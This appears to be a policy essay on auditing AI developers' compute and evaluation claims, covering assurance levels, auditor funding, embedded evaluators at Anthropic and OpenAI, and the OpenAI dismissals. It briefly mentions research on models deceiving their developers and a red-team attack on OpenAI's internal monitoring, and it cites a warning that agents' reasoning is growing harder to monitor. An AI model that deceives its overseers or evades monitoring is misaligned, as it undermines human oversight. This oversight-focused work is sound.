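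For most duplicates, a regulator would have to rely on general bans on false statements. If a developer lists one biology evaluation twice in the documents it gives the Commission, it has probably supplied misleading information. If it announces 10 million GPU-hours of safety compute on its website but used only half of that, the AI Act may not apply, because the Act doesn't require such announcements. SB 53 would apply only if the figure amounted to a statement about catastrophic risk or about the developer's framework. General laws against misleading customers and investors might cover other cases.

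A government can avoid this problem if it has something to offer in return. South Korea's ministry could eliminate Naver because training from scratch was a condition of the competition. A regulator that funds a developer, or gives it credit for a pledge, can make access to the job logs a condition of the funding or credit.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Readers of an audit also need to know how thoroughly the auditor checked the records. ISAE 3000, the international standard for audits of information other than past financial accounts, defines two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to conclude that a claim is correct in all material respects. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and reports only that nothing came to their attention to suggest the claim is materially wrong.

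Suppose a developer claims 10 million GPU-hours. An auditor giving limited assurance might interview the compute team, compare the total with last year's and ask about anything unusual. Reasonable assurance would probably also require the cloud company's records, a full search for duplicates and tests of individual jobs. An auditor who never searched for duplicates could honestly give limited assurance on a total that counted the same run twice. A developer that advertises a clean audit should therefore say which level of assurance it received.

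### Four levels for AI audits

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much the auditor has to trust the company:

| Level | Time | Main access | Conclusion it can support | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | API access to several model versions, and a few internal documents | The tests found no serious problem in this system | Undisclosed training runs, and any deliberate concealment |
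| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Compute allocation records, samples of logs, internal safety cases, staff interviews | The company ran the sampled evaluations as it described | Problems outside the sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, detailed logs, continuous monitoring | The company had no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Compromised monitoring equipment, or collusion |
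| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware attestation, short-notice inspections | The company followed the rules, even allowing for attempts to deceive | Entirely new methods of evasion |

In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-year. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be possible in 2027 if companies and governments invested heavily. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

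AAL-1 is usually too weak for detecting double counting, because access to compute records starts at AAL-2. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors at the lower levels to take claims about compute largely on trust. Even at AAL-2, auditors work from samples, so they should also ask for the complete list of claims and hashes and search it for duplicates.

An audit that is accurate about the part of a company it examined can also give a wrong picture of the whole company, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. For instance, an auditor might correctly confirm every GPU-hour used to train a developer's best-known model. If the developer also counted some of those hours toward an internal research model outside the audit, the company's reported total would still be too high.

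### When a small error is material

Auditors call an error material if it could reasonably change a decision someone bases on the report. Financial auditors often start with a threshold of 5%, but the US Securities and Exchange Commission warned in 1999 that a smaller error can also be material, for example if it affects whether a company complies with regulations.

For claims about AI, the distance to the nearest limit is a better guide than a fixed percentage:

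| Reported figure | Limit that matters | Error that would change the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Just over 1% |
| 5.7 × 10²² FLOP (EngGPT2) | 10²³ FLOP | About 75% |
| 11 evaluations | A pledge of at least 10 | 2 duplicates |
| 30 evaluations | A pledge of at least 10 | 21 duplicates |

Small errors also add up. If the developer in the first row had left out three jobs, each equal to 0.4% of its total, the three together would take the model over the threshold, though none would alone.

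The EU allows a 30% margin on estimates, so an auditor might find no errors in the first row's figure and still be unable to tell which side of the threshold the model is on. The report should then say that the evidence is inconclusive. But the developer should remove any known duplicate, however small, because it isn't a matter of estimation.

An error can also be material because it casts doubt on the rest of the report. If 2 of the 30 evaluations a developer reports are duplicates, it has still kept its pledge of 10. But if an employee renamed the duplicates to hide the repetition, the auditor has good reason to distrust the other 28.

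### Who pays the auditor

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing the company's accounts, and overlooked signs of fraud. AI evaluators are often much smaller than Andersen was, so losing one large client could hurt them more.

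Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluations. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in the work over five years, although Anthropic said that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter saying that, as minimum conditions for independence, evaluators should not belong to AI companies, accept payment that depends on their findings, or have other significant business with the companies. Accenture also promotes Anthropic's products to businesses, so it seems to fail the last condition unless that work is minor.

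METR is funded mainly by donations, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Its donors include charitable foundations and the UK's AI Security Institute, and it earns a small part of its income from advising the European AI Office. METR says it takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies. But it receives a significant amount of free access to the companies' models. METR has disclosed that this access, along with its work on unreleased models, encourages "a cordial relationship with AI companies", NPR reported. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser, have also questioned METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to AFP.

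Koivula and Tlaie propose that the largest companies pay into a common fund, run by an independent nonprofit, which would choose and pay the assessors and rotate them between companies. If each company contributed 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a company that spent $19 billion would pay about $10 million, and one that spent $100 billion would pay $50 million. This seems better than having companies pay their assessors directly or relying on donors, provided the companies don't control the nonprofit's board. AAL-3 would also require someone other than the audited company to provide the money.

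### Who chooses the scope

The developer usually decides who examines it and for how long. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio agreed to five business days to test GPT-6 Astra before its release but received four. The reporting standard SecureBio follows says evaluators often need at least 20. NPR reports that SecureBio narrowed its assessment. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), other testers described getting days instead of weeks and sharing one access point with a usage cap.

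An auditor looking for duplicates needs the right to trace a job number across the developer's records. If the agreed scope is "safety compute in 2026", the matching entry might be in the 2025 accounts or the product budget, and the developer could refuse to open either without breaking the agreement. The contract should therefore let the auditor examine any record that might contain a suspected duplicate.

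Access to documents alone may not help auditors much. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless as none. But he and the law professor Lilian Edwards worry that auditors who work alongside a company's staff will start to identify with them. Rotating the auditors and having someone outside the company review their conclusions should help.

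### What embedded evaluators may publish

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, describes three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio) | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
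| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can challenge publicly |
| Third (METR) | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings. This is considerably better than what the companies first wanted, since Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish.

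Evaluators still have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. If "architecture" includes the number of parameters, an evaluator in a compute audit couldn't calculate training compute from the model and would have to rely on the hardware records. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic will generally try to share architecture details after an internal review when the stakes justify it.

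Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute as an example of information too commercially sensitive to publish, and presents giving evaluators access as the alternative to publication. But METR's task is to assess risk, which it could do well without comparing Anthropic's GPU-hours with the company's public claims. A regulator that wants that comparison should ask for it separately.

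OpenAI's terms vary between its four assessors. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which describes these terms, thezvi welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman pledged in September.

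Under its terms, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This would be a serious obstacle in an audit of double counting. If an engineer said that two reported training runs were the same run, and OpenAI didn't confirm it, the assessor would need the job log before publishing. The rule is a reasonable safeguard against rumours if the assessor can get the log, but otherwise it lets the company suppress the finding. Apollo may still disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

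Evaluators have already published unwelcome conclusions. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that the section on AI that automates research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because METR considered a staff survey weak evidence. METR also spent three weeks with the nonprofit Redwood Research attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring, and published a report on the new weaknesses they found. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

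Readers can judge redactions better if the evaluator describes their effect. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. An audit of compute could include a similar statement, such as "OpenAI removed the number of chips, but we checked the total".

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026, a dispute over contact with outside evaluators became public when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

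OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its statement of 9 October, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, said that the breach went beyond what the three had described in an open letter, and that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The Wall Street Journal, in a report carried by Hindustan Times, said OpenAI suspected them of leaking details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher. Security staff found that some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal to talk to that person.

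The researchers dispute this. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. He wrote that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR without saying what he had done wrong. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Balesni understood OpenAI to be accusing him of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the three said in their letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

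Talking to METR may have been Korbak's job, but he may still have used a channel that OpenAI prohibited. OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, so outsiders can't settle the dispute. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, other employees may now be afraid to talk to an auditor. Before an audit begins, the developer and auditor should agree in writing who may talk to the auditor, about what and through which channel. The channel should keep a record, which would protect both the employee and the company.

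Whistleblower laws only partly fill this gap. SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the Attorney General, a federal authority or responsible people inside the company, but its list of recipients doesn't include private evaluators such as METR. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive covers reports of breaches of the AI Act. An employee who reported that a voluntary pledge counted the same GPU-hours twice might have no protection under either law.

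### Trade secrets and cost

Developers have good reasons to worry about leaks. An evaluator may work for several competitors, and a list of training jobs could show a rival how efficiently the developer trains its models. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for accessing public models and had later probed its systems, although METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

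These concerns justify restricting how an auditor sees the records, but seldom justify refusing to show them. Companies considering a merger already let a separate "clean team" examine secrets in a controlled room, and Brundage and colleagues suggest the same for AI audits. Similarly, METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. An audit for duplicates also needs less information than a safety assessment. Hashes, dates, job numbers and GPU-hours are usually enough, and the auditor can examine them on the developer's premises without taking copies.

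If a developer still refuses without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues recommend that the auditor draw an adverse inference. For a milestone claim, the fairest way to do this is to give the developer no credit. The developer made the claim and should be able to support it, although the refusal doesn't prove that the claim is false.

Cost is a stronger objection for small companies. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2 and several million dollars a year at the higher levels. A $1 million AAL-2 audit would cost 0.2% of revenue for a company at SB 53's $500 million threshold, but 10% for a company with $10 million in revenue. A developer far below every threshold could reasonably submit only a claims register and its invoices.

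### What follows a finding

The auditor should first show the finding to the developer, which may have an innocent explanation or a record the auditor lacked. The developer should be able to correct facts but not negotiate the conclusion.

If the duplicate is real, the developer corrects the register and every report that used the figure. Consider again the run over New Year that the developer in the invented register reported in two years:

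| Year | Reported GPU-hours | Correct GPU-hours | If the developer only deletes the 2026 entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 245,760 | 122,880 | 245,760 |
| 2026 | 246,000 | 122,880 | 0 |

Deleting the second entry would correct the two-year total but leave both annual figures wrong. The developer has to restate the 2025 report as well, as companies do when they find a material error in old accounts. The restated report should show the old figure, the new one and the reason for the change. When Anthropic issued two versions of a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) similarly published a review of each and explained how the reviews differed.

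The regulator then withdraws any credit that depended on the wrong figure. If the developer had pledged 200,000 GPU-hours a year, it missed its pledge in both years while appearing to keep it. Any public list of kept pledges should change too, as should any grant or exemption the developer received for keeping them.

Penalties should depend on intent and on what the developer did next. If a crashed job stayed open in the scheduler, the developer should correct the report and improve its software. If a developer renamed a classifier and its emails discuss the renaming, it should be fined where the law allows. Penalties should be lower for developers who promptly report their own mistakes, so that they have less reason to hide them.

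California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation equals about 26 minutes of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $20 billion. Losing credit for a pledge and having to publish corrected figures would probably hurt such a company more.
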